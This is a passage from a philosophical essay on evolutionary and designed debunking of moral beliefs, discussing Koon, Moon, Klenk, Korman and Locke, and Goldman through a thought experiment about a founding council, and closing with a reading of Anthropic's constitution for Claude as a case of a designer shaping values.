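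The history of an instrument can have the same effect. In Koon's earlier paper, a physicist hands Pete a clicking box with headphones and tells him that it detects morphic resonance fields. Pete then learns from the manufacturer that the box is a metronome the factory rejected because it could not keep time. He should stop treating the clicks as a sign of anything, although he knows no more about the fields than before. Koon's explanation is that things made for one job are useless for most others, just as a heart pumps blood well but cannot do arithmetic.

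Koon also imagines people discovering that sinister aliens had implanted all their moral instincts at birth, to make them docile slaves and consumers. Koon thinks these people should stop trusting those instincts and suspend judgement about what is right. Someone might object that this assumes docility is not the highest good, which is a moral claim. Koon answers that people who suspend judgement leave open the possibility that docility is the highest good, but give it no more weight than the many other things morality might require.

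His general view, which he calls calibrationism, is that people should adjust their confidence in their beliefs to fit the evidence of their reliability. This does not involve testing moral beliefs against an outside standard. Koon's argument assumes that people have no other faculty for checking them.

The examples of the father, the metronome and the aliens seem to refute the principle as Koon states it. A person can lose her reason to trust a source while knowing nothing about its subject. Losing that reason might not show that her beliefs are probably false, as Vavova asks the debunker to show, but a defeater need not show that.

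Koon's other argument, which compares evolution to roulette, is weaker. Small changes in conditions can make a species evolve very differently. On one theory, chimpanzees became more violent than bonobos because they had to compete with gorillas for food, while bonobos lived across the Congo River, where there were no gorillas. Human morality might have turned out very differently too. Koon argues that since many of the possible moralities contradict one another, most of them must contain a good deal of error, so a process that produces one more or less by chance is unreliable.

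Vavova had already discussed a similar case, in which someone decides who the nineteenth American president was by drawing one of 45 names from a hat. She says that people distrust this method only because they already know the draw is unconnected to history, and that the debunker may not assume the same about evolution and morality. Koon replies that the contradictions are enough.

Contradictions between possible human moralities are enough to limit how reliable the process that produces them can be, but the limit may be high. For example, if two possible evolutionary histories would lead people to different answers on 40 of 100 yes-or-no moral questions, exactly one history gives the right answer to each of those 40. If both are right about the other 60, they average 80 correct answers out of 100. The limit can be much lower when a question has many possible answers, because if ten histories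 give ten different answers, at least nine are wrong. So the strength of the comparison depends on how widely human moralities could have varied.

Koon accepts that a few instincts, such as seeing one's own pain as bad and a mother's affection for her children, would have evolved in almost any conditions. Skarsaune and Enoch start from beliefs close to these. Such instincts could still be unreliable, but because they would have evolved anyway, the comparison with roulette gives no reason to doubt them.

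Koon intends his argument from function to cover things that people design as well as things that evolve, so it applies to the settlement. Whether it gives the descendants a reason for distrust depends on what the council designed their values to do. If the council wanted a calm community, the descendants are in Pete's position, since they have been treating a device for keeping order as a detector of what is good. If the council wanted them to have true beliefs about what is good, they are more like someone whose box was built as a detector, and Koon's argument gives them no reason for distrust. But the box might still not work if its maker misunderstood what it was supposed to detect.

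### Plantinga's pill

Moon approaches the question through a thought experiment that Plantinga used to argue that people who believe in evolution and reject the supernatural cannot trust their own minds. Suppose you take a pill called XX, knowing that it destroys the cognitive reliability of 95 per cent of those who take it. You now have a defeater for the belief that your faculties are reliable. You might infer from the coherence of your thoughts that the pill did not affect you, but you would be making that inference with faculties that the pill has probably ruined.

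In one version of the story, a scientist you know to be trustworthy tells you before you take the pill that you are among the 5 per cent who are immune. Moon thinks you then never get a reason to doubt yourself, because you know the pill cannot hurt you. In another version, the scientist tells you two hours after you took it. This reassurance does not help, because a person whose mind the pill had ruined might misunderstand the scientist or imagine the conversation.

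The order in which you learn things does not usually matter like this. Suppose you visit a factory and see a widget that looks red. The foreman tells you that red lamps are making everything look red, and a reliable friend tells you that the foreman tells every new visitor this lie. You can go on believing that the widget is red whether your friend speaks before or after the foreman, because the foreman's remark casts doubt on what you see but not on your ability to listen to your friend.

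Moon uses Plantinga's term "defeater-deflector" for information that prevents a doubt from arising, and distinguishes it from information that removes an existing doubt. He argues that if the evolutionary story has already made Enoch's moral beliefs doubtful, Enoch cannot use one of them, that survival is good, to remove the doubt. The belief could help him only if it had prevented the doubt from arising.

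Extra information often prevents a doubt. If all you know about Alexa is that she is fifteen, you should not expect her to solve an advanced calculus problem, but you should if you also know that she is a mathematical genius taking advanced courses at MIT. Similarly, the probability that people's moral faculties are reliable may be low given only evolution and moral realism, but moderately high if we also assume that survival is good.

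But there must be some limit on what people may add. If they could add the claim that their moral faculties are reliable, the probability of that claim would rise to 1, and no evidence of this kind could make anyone doubt herself. Plantinga admits that he has no complete account of which additions are legitimate, and Moon does not offer one.

Another of Moon's cases shows that holding a belief before a doubt arises is not enough to let you use it against that doubt. You are sitting in a room after dinner and already believe that the wall is red and a bowl is white. A reliable friend then tells you that someone mixed a pill into your food that ruins the colour vision of 95 per cent of those who eat it. You cannot use your earlier belief about the wall to show that your colour vision is working, because all your beliefs about the colours in the room are now in doubt.

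The person whom the scientist reassured before she took XX relies on her own faculties when she remembers the conversation, and this seems legitimate even though the pill threatens all her faculties. Moon concludes that it is not always wrong to defend a faculty with beliefs it produced, and that realists do not beg the question simply by doing so. He does not know whether realists are more like her or the diner who ate YY, but he suspects they are like the diner.

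### Klenk's reply

In *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, Klenk (2017) doubts that the early reassurance works even in Moon's own example, because the pill threatens memory along with everything else. Anton is immune, and remembers a scientist telling him so last week. Bert is not immune but has an equally vivid, false memory of the same conversation, so neither can tell by introspection which of them he is.

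How far Anton should trust his memory depends on how often the pill produces false ones. Suppose 1,000 people take it, and the scientist has already spoken to all 50 who are immune. If 100 of the other 950 falsely remember such a conversation, then 150 people have the memory, and a third of them are immune. If only 10 falsely remember one, then 60 people have the memory, and 50 of them, about 83 per cent, are immune. A bystander who had not taken the pill could do this calculation, but Anton would have to wonder whether he had done it correctly.

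Klenk thinks that Moon's verdict can be right only if defeaters may depend on facts that a person cannot detect. Anton's immunity could then protect his beliefs even if he cannot tell that he is immune. Many philosophers accept views of this kind, but such views do not help Anton decide what to think.

Klenk's other objections concern the comparison with morality. In Moon's story, the scientist has not taken the pill. But evolution shaped everybody's moral faculties, so it is unclear who would correspond to the scientist. People might turn to moral experts, but would then have to explain how the experts came to be reliable. The story also depends on a time before the pill, and nobody can point to a day when evolution began to affect their moral judgement.

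Klenk also disagrees with Moon about which pill is the more hopeful model for realists. XX threatens every faculty, but YY does not affect memory. If a scientist had told the diner that YY would not affect her, she could safely remember this, because her memory is not in doubt. To be in her position, realists would need a source of information that does not depend on moral judgement but still shows whether moral judgement is reliable. Klenk concludes that evolutionary biology could not be that source, because caring for one's children would have been advantageous whether or not any moral belief was true.

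### Grounds for trust before and after the discovery

Imagine that two of the settlement's descendants, Ilse and Jonas, each talk to a retired judge from another town who dealt with the council for many years. The judge tells both of them that the council's members kept their promises, listened to criticism and wanted to know the truth. Ilse hears this years before she learns about the breeding and the lessons, while Jonas hears it the week after he reads the archive.

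Ilse is more like the diner, who looked at the red wall before hearing about the pill but after eating it, than like the person whom Moon's scientist reassured in advance. She does seem to resemble that person, because she had good grounds to trust the council before she had any reason to doubt it. But the scientist spoke before the pill could do any damage, and the council's methods had already affected Ilse when she met the judge. If the council's lessons made people too ready to believe anything good about the council, they affected how Ilse weighed the judge's words just as much as they affected Jonas.

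The lessons may instead have changed what the descendants value but not their ability to weigh testimony. Ilse could then rely on the judge's report, but so could Jonas, just as the factory visitor can rely on a friend who speaks after the foreman. In either case, Ilse gains very little from hearing the judge first.

Ilse may have one practical advantage over Jonas, because she had nothing at stake. Klenk observes that people who have taken the pill would very much like to remember that they are immune, which makes their memories less trustworthy. Jonas was also hoping for good news when he went to see the judge, so he may have asked gentler questions than Ilse did.

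Someone who moved to the settlement at forty could be in the position of the person reassured in advance. If she had studied the council's conduct and found good reason to trust it before attending any of its lessons, the lessons could not have influenced her assessment. Her earlier upbringing and evolution would still have shaped the values she brought with her. But the archive raises doubt about what this council did, and she formed her opinion of the council before it had done anything to her.

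Nobody born in the settlement could have done the same. The council's lessons began in childhood, and its breeding began before any of the descendants existed. A descendant cannot look back to a time when her judgement was free of the council's influence, so she has to look for abilities that its methods did not affect. Outsiders may be able to help her find them, because the council did not breed or teach the people in the next town. Evolution, however, shaped everyone, which is why Klenk could find no one to play the scientist's part.

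## Whether the good must help explain the instilled values

Suppose the descendants are allowed to assume that cooperation is good. They can point out that any council would have taught cooperation, because a settlement without it would have collapsed, and that cooperation could not easily have been bad. This would show that they were unlikely to be wrong about it. Korman and Locke think this reasoning fails because of something the people who use it admit, though they don't accuse those people of begging the question.

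Enoch admits that moral beliefs have no explanatory link to moral truths, meaning that the truths do not help explain why people hold the beliefs, and holding a moral belief does not help make it true. Korman and Locke argue that this admission is itself a defeater, so once Enoch makes it, he can no longer rely on the belief that survival is good. By the same argument, if the descendants admit this about the council's lessons, they can no longer rely on the belief that cooperation is good.

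### The fortune-telling ball

In Korman and Locke's opening example, you ask a toy fortune-telling ball who has a crush on you, and you believe its answers until you realise that it is only a toy. Other people's feelings did not influence the ball's answers, and believing that somebody likes you does not make it true. You should give up these beliefs. Enoch's defenders can agree, but they disagree with Korman and Locke about why.

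The defenders can reply that the missing link is a problem only because it indicates that your beliefs could easily have been false. On this view, there is nothing wrong with beliefs that lack a link but could not easily have been false. Moral beliefs seem to be of this kind, on Enoch's argument. Feeding one's children is good because it keeps them alive. If history had gone slightly differently, it would still have been good, and selection would still have favoured the belief that it is. So people are right about feeding their children, and would have been right in any circumstances much like the actual ones.

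Korman and Locke think that the lack of an explanatory link to the facts is enough to undermine a belief. If so, Enoch can't rely on the belief that survival is good, because he has already undermined it by admitting that it lacks such a link. To support their view, Korman and Locke look for cases in which a belief lacks this link but runs little risk of error.

### When a belief could not easily have been false

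Philosophers often measure the risk of error in one of two ways. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it if it had been false. It is safe if the person could not easily have been wrong about the matter.

Lois has a strong intuition that Goldbach's conjecture is true, meaning that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. She then watches a video of a hypnotist flipping a coin to choose between this intuition and the opposite one, and then giving her this one. She should stop believing the conjecture. But suppose she accepts, as many philosophers once did, that any claim about what would happen if a mathematical truth were false is automatically true. She can then conclude, from her belief in the conjecture, that she would not have believed it had it been false. By her own reasoning her belief is sensitive, but this gives her no reason to keep it.

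Some beliefs are insensitive but reasonable. If you have seen Omar's new shoes, you know that he has them and that you are not mistaken about it. But if you had been mistaken, you would still have thought that you were not. Korman and Locke conclude that insensitivity alone does not make a belief unreasonable.

Safety handles Lois's case better, because the coin could easily have landed the other way and left her with a false belief. It does not handle the case of Jack, who believes that protons cause a certain kind of streak in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible. Some Martians whose intelligence had impressed him told him this. He later discovers that they had done no physics and said it only because they liked the sound of the word "proton". A law of Martian psychology makes them like it, so they could not easily have told him anything else, and the laws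 of physics ensure that protons do cause the streaks. If Jack may use his belief about protons as a premise, he can show that he could not easily have been wrong, but he still ought to give up the belief.

Korman and Locke's *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat* describes a later case that is closer to a designer with motives of its own. Fred believes Fermat's Last Theorem because he remembers a mathematician telling him that someone had proved it. He then learns that his informant belonged to a society of Fermat's descendants who know nothing about any proof but tell people there is one to profit from the theorem's reputation. The society chose Fred because he likes to impress people with mathematical trivia, and it always reaches the people it chooses. The theorem could not have been false, and Fred could not easily have failed to believe it, but what he has learned takes away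 his reason for believing it. The descendants of a council that taught deference to protect its own reputation would be in much the same position, even if deference is good and the council would never have taught anything else.

Justin Clarke-Doane and Dan Baras defend safety by also counting mistakes the person's method could easily have produced on similar questions. Informants who don't care about the truth would probably have misled Fred about something else. But the result depends on how we describe his method. It could be trusting what people tell him, trusting members of this society, or trusting people with something to gain, and each would produce a different number of mistakes.

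Clarke-Doane also asks how information could oblige people to give up their beliefs without threatening their judgement that those beliefs were almost bound to be true. Korman and Locke reply that the information does threaten that judgement, because it takes away the grounds for it, even though it doesn't show that the judgement is false. Jack relied on his belief about protons to work out that he was bound to be right about them. This reply is consistent, but it already assumes that a missing link undermines a belief directly. Support for that assumption has to come from cases like Jack's and Fred's.

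### Two worries that can come apart

Cutter thinks debunkers raise two worries about moral realism. One is that it would be a major coincidence if people's moral beliefs were largely correct. The other is that someone could explain all those beliefs without mentioning any moral truths.

If someone guesses the combination of a vault and reads the documents inside, her beliefs about them have only the problem of coincidence, because the documents explain what she believes. Beliefs about parental duty may have only the problem of explanation. Perhaps evolution was almost certain to make intelligent parents think that they should provide for their children. It might then be no great coincidence that they are right, but the truth about their duties would still play no part in explaining what they think.

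Cutter argues that realists need to answer both worries. To show why the lack of an explanation matters in its own right, he borrows a case from Dustin Crummett. All goblins have a powerful intuition that there is a deity, the Judge, who exists necessarily and rewards or punishes everyone after death. The Judge did not create the world and does nothing else in it, so the goblins know that he did not cause their intuition. They also know that it evolved because goblins are naturally mischievous and would not cooperate unless they expected judgement after death.

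By the goblins' own account, the Judge had to exist, and evolution could not easily have given them a different belief. It still seems irrational for them to keep believing in him. The case would be the same if a founding council had taught goblin children about the Judge to make them cooperate.

In *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology*, Lutz first takes up Enoch's challenge to explain why moral beliefs and moral truths so often match. Lutz regards this as a question about how good a theory realism is. A theory is worse if it leaves a striking pattern unexplained, but it does not follow that nobody knows any moral truths. A person can also know something about a subject without having a good overall record on it. Someone who believes many conspiracy theories about Kennedy's assassination can still know that he was shot.

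A perfect record may not be enough for knowledge either. In one example, a stage hypnotist makes Connie believe, whenever she hears a bell, that methane is a compound of carbon and hydrogen. He picked the claim at random and thinks it is false. Connie's way of forming this belief can never produce a false one, because it produces only one belief and that belief is necessarily true. Lutz says she is still right by accident, since the chemistry of methane has nothing to do with why she believes it. If he is correct, the descendants could answer all of 100 moral questions correctly and still know none of the answers.

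Other philosophers still treat coincidence as central to the problem. Bhogal (2023), for instance, tries to say in what sense the match between moral beliefs and moral truths would be a coincidence.

### Whether a shared cause is enough

Some reasonable beliefs have no direct link to the facts they are about. If you see a fire in the fireplace and conclude that smoke is coming out of the chimney, the smoke doesn't explain your belief, but the fire explains both the smoke and your belief. Enoch's third factor, the fact that feeding children keeps them alive, likewise explains both a belief and the fact it is about.

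Korman and Locke answer with a variation on Jack's case. Jack learns from a reliable source that someone has fired a proton through a cloud chamber and concludes, without looking, that it left a streak. The proton explains both the streak and his belief, but he relied on what the Martians told him to reach that belief, so he should not hold it. A third factor can show that a belief matches the facts without restoring the believer's right to the assumption that connects them. Enoch relies on the assumption that survival is good in the same way that Jack relies on the assumption that protons leave streaks.

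Lutz adds that shared causes are too easy to find. If everything goes back to the Big Bang, then every belief shares a cause with every fact, and even a lucky guess has an indirect link to the truth. He thinks a shared cause can give us knowledge only when we infer the belief from things we know more directly, as when we infer smoke from fire, and that a belief held without inference needs a direct explanatory link to the fact to count as knowledge.

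*Third-Factor Explanations in Epistemological Explanationism* (2024) takes the most lenient position. It defends the view that a belief can be justified if the believer is entitled to think that a third factor explains both the belief and the fact, and it rejects Korman and Locke's objections. But even if a third factor is enough, Enoch may not be able to find one for the basic moral truths, where he needs it most. Cutter notes that third factors work only for moral truths that depend on further moral truths, as the goodness of eating depends on the goodness of survival. If it is a basic moral truth that people should avoid harming others, the effects of avoiding harm don't explain why it is true, so a third factor cannot connect that truth to anyone's belief in it. And if people have to give up their basic moral beliefs, they lose the premises that supported their beliefs about eating and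 feeding children.

### Moral occasionalism

Korman and Locke need a rule that rules out Jack's belief but not your belief about the smoke. In 2020 they suggested that people should give up a belief if they think no facts from its subject area help explain it. Your belief about the smoke passes this test because the smoke you have seen come out of chimneys before helps explain it.

Killoren objects that a single fact usually belongs to several subject areas. The fact that the sun will burn out in five billion years belongs to both physics and the study of the distant future, and no facts about the distant future explain what anyone believes now. If a belief needs an explanation from every area it belongs to, astronomers should give up this prediction. If one area is enough, moral beliefs can meet the requirement too, because ethics covers the natural facts that make acts wrong as well as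 which acts are wrong.

Killoren calls the view that fits this second reading moral occasionalism. The name comes from philosophers such as Malebranche, who thought that minds and physical things never affect each other and that God coordinates them. Killoren illustrates the view with the burning cat, whose pain both makes the act wrong and leads the onlooker to think so. On this view, facts within ethics explain moral beliefs, but wrongness itself explains none of them. Enoch's version cannot satisfy the second reading so easily, because a subject area that combines moral truths with evolutionary history looks arbitrary. Killoren says he has defended moral occasionalism against one argument but has not shown that it is true.

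In their later paper, Korman and Locke agree that there seems to be no principled way to pick out the right subject area, and they abandon the rule. Their new rule concerns the facts a person treats as reasons for a belief. The belief loses its justification if she is not entitled to think those facts support it, given everything else she ought to believe. The fact that all past ravens have been black supports the belief that the next one will be black. But the fact that there is a proton in the chamber supports the belief that there is a streak only if one adds that protons leave streaks.

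Moral occasionalism looks weaker under this rule. The onlooker's reason is the cat's pain, and a debunker will say that the pain supports the verdict that the act was wrong only if we also assume that causing such pain is wrong. The onlooker got that belief from the same evolutionary history. A realist can reply that the pain supports the verdict on its own, as past observations of ravens support a prediction. The debunker seems to have the better case. Lutz remarks that someone who thinks killing is good may be morally confused, but isn't making a conceptual mistake, as someone who talks of married bachelors is. Creatures with a different history could likewise accept every fact about the cat's pain and deny that the act was wrong, without making a mistake in logic.

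### A designer who knows what is good

Two of Korman and Locke's cases help show that a designer can provide what Enoch's account lacks. Edmund wonders whether there is ice on the pond, so he asks his mother how cold it was last night. In the first case, she has watched the morning news and truthfully tells him that the temperature fell well below freezing. The cold explains the news report, the report explains what she says, and what she says explains what Edmund believes. In the second case, she has a hunch that the night was warm and wants to deceive him, so she tells him it was freezing, which happens to be true. Edmund believes the same true thing in both cases, but he is responding to how cold it was only in the first.

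Suppose Edmund's mother had a hunch that it was freezing, was right by luck, and told him because she wanted him to know the truth. Even though she meant well, the cold would still play no part in what he believes. So the link between a fact and a belief depends on what the informant knows, and good intentions matter because they lead the informant to share it.

A council that aimed at the good as such, and knew that cooperation was good, would have taught cooperation because it was good, so the goodness of cooperation would help explain why the descendants value it. A council that cared only about survival would have taught the same lessons whether or not survival was good. Its descendants would be in Jack's position, even if their values were perfectly accurate. If the council instead gave people a real ability to recognise what is good, the truth could explain their beliefs directly. But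 if the council hit on this ability by luck, the problem of coincidence would return.

So the designer version of the reply can succeed where Enoch's original fails. Korman and Locke leave room for this in their list of answers that survive their argument. One is the theistic view that an intelligent designer gets its moral knowledge from the moral truths themselves, then ensures that evolution produces reliable moral faculties. The other two are that moral truths are natural facts that help cause people's beliefs, and that people grasp moral truths by something like perception.

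The descendants may have been lucky in their founders and still be connected to what those founders knew. In another version of Edmund's story, aliens who look like his mother have invaded the house, and any of them would have told him that the night was warm. By chance, he asks his real mother. Korman and Locke think he does not know how cold it was, because he could so easily have asked an alien. But they think he is still responding to the cold. Similarly, an ignorant council could easily have founded the settlement, but that does not disconnect the descendants from what the actual council knew.

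### How a designer could know

A designer can connect the descendants' values to the good only if the good helps explain the designer's own beliefs. Otherwise, the question of where the descendants' values came from arises again for the designer's. On Enoch's view, moral truths cause nothing, so they could not have caused the council's beliefs. Lutz goes further and defines non-natural facts as facts that cannot explain anyone's observations. If moral truths are non-natural in this sense, no council, however wise, could have known them directly.

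The descendants have an easier task if moral truths are natural facts. If Copp is right that moral truths concern what a society needs, the council could have learned that cooperation is good by watching what happened when neighbours helped each other and when they did not. The good would then explain the council's belief in an ordinary way. But the descendants would have to defend Copp's theory, including his answer to Street's question about why anyone has reason to follow the code that serves a society best.

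Someone who thinks moral truths are not natural facts can suppose the council perceived them. Cutter suggests that when a mind directly perceives a truth, the truth is part of the perception and so helps to explain the resulting belief. If God perceives moral truths in this way, the truth about promises would help to explain any intuition about promises that God had planted in people.

Cutter is less confident that human beings perceive moral truths in this way. He tentatively prefers the view that they have only impressions of what is true, which can be false. The impression that promises are binding would then affect someone's beliefs in the same way whether or not it was true, so its truth would not help explain those beliefs. If Cutter is right, God could supply the link between the good and the instilled values, but a human council could not do so through its own intuitions. At best,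 it could pass on intuitions it got from God.

Even if there is a link, the descendants need to be entitled to believe in it. Korman and Locke let people use a disputed belief when checking whether they are entitled to believe in such a link. For example, a woman who believes in a Creator of All Things learns that her belief is a by-product of evolution. She may reason that if there is such a Creator, the Creator is responsible for evolution, and so for her belief. The goblins cannot reason this way about the Judge, because they accept that he had nothing to do with their intuition.

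The descendants can apply the same test by supposing that all three of their values are good and asking whether that would explain why the council taught them. It might well explain why the council taught cooperation, since the council had seen what cooperation did for people. But if the council taught deference only to keep people from going hungry because half the settlement ignored a plan, then deference could be good without that explaining why the council taught it.

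## Finding out what a designer was aiming at

To learn whether the council taught deference because it was good or only because it kept people fed, the descendants have to find out what the council was trying to do. That question is separate from whether the council's aim was good. Historians and psychologists routinely study people's aims, and the descendants can do the same without relying much on the values they doubt, as long as they describe the council's aims in words that neither praise nor blame.

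### Describing an aim without judging it

Someone who calls the council benevolent implies both that it wanted something for its people and that this was a good thing to want. "Wise", "caring" and "open-minded" also combine description with judgment, so descendants who use these words will probably be relying on their instilled values without noticing. They would do better to ask whether the council kept books by people who disagreed with it, and what happened to teachers who used those books.

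The phrase "aiming at the good as such" also contains an evaluative word, but here the word only describes what someone else believed. A historian who doesn't believe in God can still establish that monks copied manuscripts to please God. Similarly, the descendants can ask whether the council taught contentment because it believed contentment was good, and whether it would have stopped if persuaded otherwise. Both answers depend on what the council believed, so the descendants don't have to decide whether contentment is good.

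Most councils believe their lessons are good, so it matters more whether this one would have changed its lessons if they had proved wrong. The descendants can consider whether the council was error-seeking, and wanted later generations to find its mistakes, or approval-seeking, and wanted their admiration. Real motives are usually mixed, and some councils fit neither description. For example, a council might sincerely aim at the good but burn its critics' books because it was certain they would corrupt the young. Its sincerity would not help the descendants much, because such a council would never have discovered its mistakes.

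### Records, incentives and sacrifices

In a statement kept in the archive, the council said it wanted later generations to live good lives. This is weak evidence, because a council seeking approval would have written the same thing, especially if it expected its descendants to read the statement. Minutes, letters and rejected drafts are better evidence, since the people who wrote them had less reason to make a good impression. Private arguments among members about whether contentment would improve people's lives would support the council's public account, but private agreement that contented people complain less would not. Even private records can mislead, because people who want obedience often persuade themselves that it is good for everyone.

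The descendants can also ask who gained from each lesson. Cooperation benefited everybody, including the council's critics, while deference mainly benefited whoever wrote the plan, especially if it gave their own families the best land.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses how non-specialists can judge people who claim expertise, and illustrates what incentives can do with a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. When non-profit organisations had paid for the research, 38 per cent of the reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent when drug companies had paid. This is a reason to give less weight to a favourable report that a company paid for. It does not show that anyone lied, since companies may have paid for research on drugs that already looked promising.

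Lessons that worked against the council's interests reveal more about its aims. If it taught children to check the grain stores against the accounts, it made its own members easier to catch stealing. Members may also have made personal sacrifices, such as taking the poorest land. A sacrifice can win admiration, so it is better evidence when nobody was likely to hear about it. But fanatics make sacrifices too, so even a hidden one shows only that the council cared a great deal about something.

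Much of what a popular council does would make sense whether it wanted to help people or to win their approval. Teaching people to cooperate, for example, does both. The descendants will learn more from occasions when the council's stated aim conflicted with its popularity. Suppose the council said it wanted people to be healthy, then discovered that a well its founder had dug was making them ill. Closing the well would mean admitting a mistake and making everyone walk farther for water. A council that wanted approval would be tempted to blame the illness on something else.

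Freedom to leave is harder to interpret. An error-seeking council would let people go because they could then compare the settlement with other places. But an approval-seeking council might also be glad to see its critics leave, since those who stayed would approve of it. The descendants should find out whether people who left could return or write to their families, and whether the council ever asked them why they had gone.

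### The critics' books

Suppose the archive shows that the council left its critics' books in the schools. Before learning this, one descendant thought the council was equally likely to be error-seeking or approval-seeking. She estimates a probability of 0.6 that an error-seeking council would leave the books, since even such a council might think some of them too difficult for children, and a probability of 0.1 that an approval-seeking council would.

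Out of 100 councils of each kind, 60 error-seeking councils and 10 approval-seeking ones would leave the books. So 60 of the 70 councils that left them, or about 86 per cent, would be error-seeking.

But an approval-seeking council might foresee this reasoning and leave the books to look open to criticism. If that raises the probability that it leaves them to 0.5, then 60 of the 110 councils that left them would be error-seeking, or about 55 per cent. The children can still learn from the books, but the presence of the books is now very weak evidence of what the council wanted.

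The descendant may not know whether an approval-seeking council would have foreseen the test. If she thinks there is an even chance that it would, the probability that such a council would leave the books is halfway between 0.1 and 0.5, or 0.3. If the books were left, she should then be about 67 per cent confident that the council was error-seeking. If they were removed, then on her original estimates she should be only about 31 per cent confident.

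She can improve the test by finding out which critical books the council left in the schools. A council that wanted approval would prefer weak critics, or would teach children to laugh at the books before they were old enough to read them. People in the next town could tell her which critics had made the most serious objections, and she could check whether the schools had their books.

She can also look for conduct that an approval-seeking council would have had reason to avoid. Suppose the council admitted its mistake about the well. If an error-seeking council would do this with probability 0.4 and an approval-seeking one with probability 0.05, the admission multiplies the odds that the council is error-seeking by eight. Even if she starts at 55 per cent, the odds rise from about 6 to 5 to about 48 to 5, and her confidence rises to about 91 per cent. This assumes that an approval-seeking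 council would not have realised that an admission would look good. If it was shrewd enough to realise this, it may have prepared for other tests too.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), a novice can try either to settle the issue directly or to judge how reliable each expert is, and Goldman opts for judging the experts because novices lack the experts' training. The descendants have a similar reason to study the council instead of relying on their own sense of what is good. But they are worse off than Goldman's novice, because the council they are judging also shaped them.

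Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments that the experts give;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- the experts' past record.

When a designer has shaped the judge's values, evidence about interests is affected least. The descendants can learn from land registers who gained from the plan, whatever they think about deference. Goldman observes that information about interests is often among the easiest for a novice to obtain. He also warns that novices have trouble detecting a bias that everyone in a field shares. A settlement where everybody had the same lessons is an extreme case of that problem, so the descendants should ask outsiders to read the registers too.

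The council's past record helps the descendants judge it on some subjects. Goldman points out that anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. The descendants can likewise check whether the council's predictions about floods and harvests came true and whether it kept its promises. A good record would suggest that it understood the land and meant what it said. But the descendants will never be able to simply observe that contentment is a virtue, so they cannot check the council's record on values in this way.

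The council's arguments are less useful. A novice can be persuaded by an expert's argument, or can infer expertise from the way someone argues. The descendants should be wary of feeling persuaded, because their lessons may have made the council's premises seem obvious. They might still learn something from a transcript in which the council either answered every objection a visitor raised or kept changing the subject. Goldman cautions, though, that quick and fluent answers may only show good coaching.

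Agreement and appraisals are useful mainly when they come from outsiders. If the council trained the settlement's teachers and then certified them as good judges of character, the teachers' praise of the council adds very little evidence. The retired judge from another town, who dealt with the council for years, is a better witness to how its members behaved.

### Why the descendants' approval counts for so little

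Even if nearly all the descendants approve of the council, their approval is not good evidence in its favour, because an error-seeking council that taught its values well would have descendants who approve of it, and so would an approval-seeking council. Suppose a typical descendant would approve with probability 0.90 if the council was error-seeking and 0.95 if it was approval-seeking. Someone who began with even odds and then met a descendant who approved should be about 49 per cent confident that the council was error-seeking.

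On the same figures, meeting a descendant who disapproved would raise that confidence to 67 per cent, because an approval-seeking council would have worked harder to prevent disapproval. The disapproval suggests only that the council had not taken every opportunity to make people admire it, not that the council was right.

The descendants might also offer their agreement as evidence that the values themselves are correct. Goldman illustrates the problem with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. It would be a mistake to count the followers as extra witnesses, even though each is exactly as reliable as the guru.

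Goldman proves the point using probabilities. Let H be the claim that contentment is good, X the council and Y a descendant. The council's belief in H supports H to the extent that this ratio is greater than 1:

P(X believes H, given H) ÷ P(X believes H, given not-H)

To include the descendant's belief, multiply by a second ratio:

P(Y believes H, given that X believes it and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X believes it and H is false)

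If the descendant always copies the council, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so the ratio is 1 and her belief adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 if the lessons succeed 80 per cent of the time whether or not contentment is good, since 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector, and a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the council alone.

A descendant's agreement does count if she could have discovered that the council was wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The descendant might reach her view without relying on the council, or she might hear its reasons, look for objections it had not considered and find answers to them. Suppose she spent ten years in a town that despised contentment, and after that experience she would agree with the council with probability 0.6 if it was right and 0.3 if it was wrong. Her agreement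 would then double the odds that contentment is good. But if the lessons affected how she interpreted those years, the two probabilities would be closer together.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values, character and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic tries to give its Claude models. Anthropic has published the text and uses it in training. Askell and colleagues want Claude to have good values, by which they mean genuine care and ethical motivation, and the practical wisdom to act on them, not a fixed list of correct answers. They also want Claude to avoid clearly unethical actions because it has internalised good values, not merely because Anthropic approves.

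This describes a designer who aims at the good as such and tries to give the model the ability to judge for itself. But a company seeking approval could have written the same. Askell and colleagues wrote the document mainly for Claude to read, so it is more like the settlement's lessons than the council's minutes.

An earlier version became public before Anthropic was ready to release it. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the description was part of the model's training. Outsiders can compare that text with the published one to see whether the company presented its aims differently in public. But that text was also training material, so it does not record why the company chose those values over others.

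Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic has a commercial incentive that might affect which traits it brings out in Claude. This admission counts in the company's favour, although candour can also win trust. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* that Anthropic has worked to present Claude as the safer choice for businesses. A reputation for good values may therefore help it sell its products, so training Claude to be honest and careful does not show whether the company cares more about ethics or sales.

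Publishing the document at least makes the company easier to check. Joe Carlsmith (2026), one of its lead authors, said in a talk at Yale Law School that a public constitution helps people tell which of a model's behaviours the company intended. Speaking for himself rather than Anthropic, he added that the document is partly an attempt to "bind our hands", because it directs Claude not to help even Anthropic abuse the power AI brings. Like teaching children to check the grain stores, this instruction restricts the designer, though the company can still revise the document.

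Claude's constitution gives two reasons for hoping that Claude will endorse the document's core values after careful reflection. Endorsement is good for Claude itself, and merely imposed values are likely to be "brittle" under pressure. Neither reason depends on endorsement being evidence that the values are correct.

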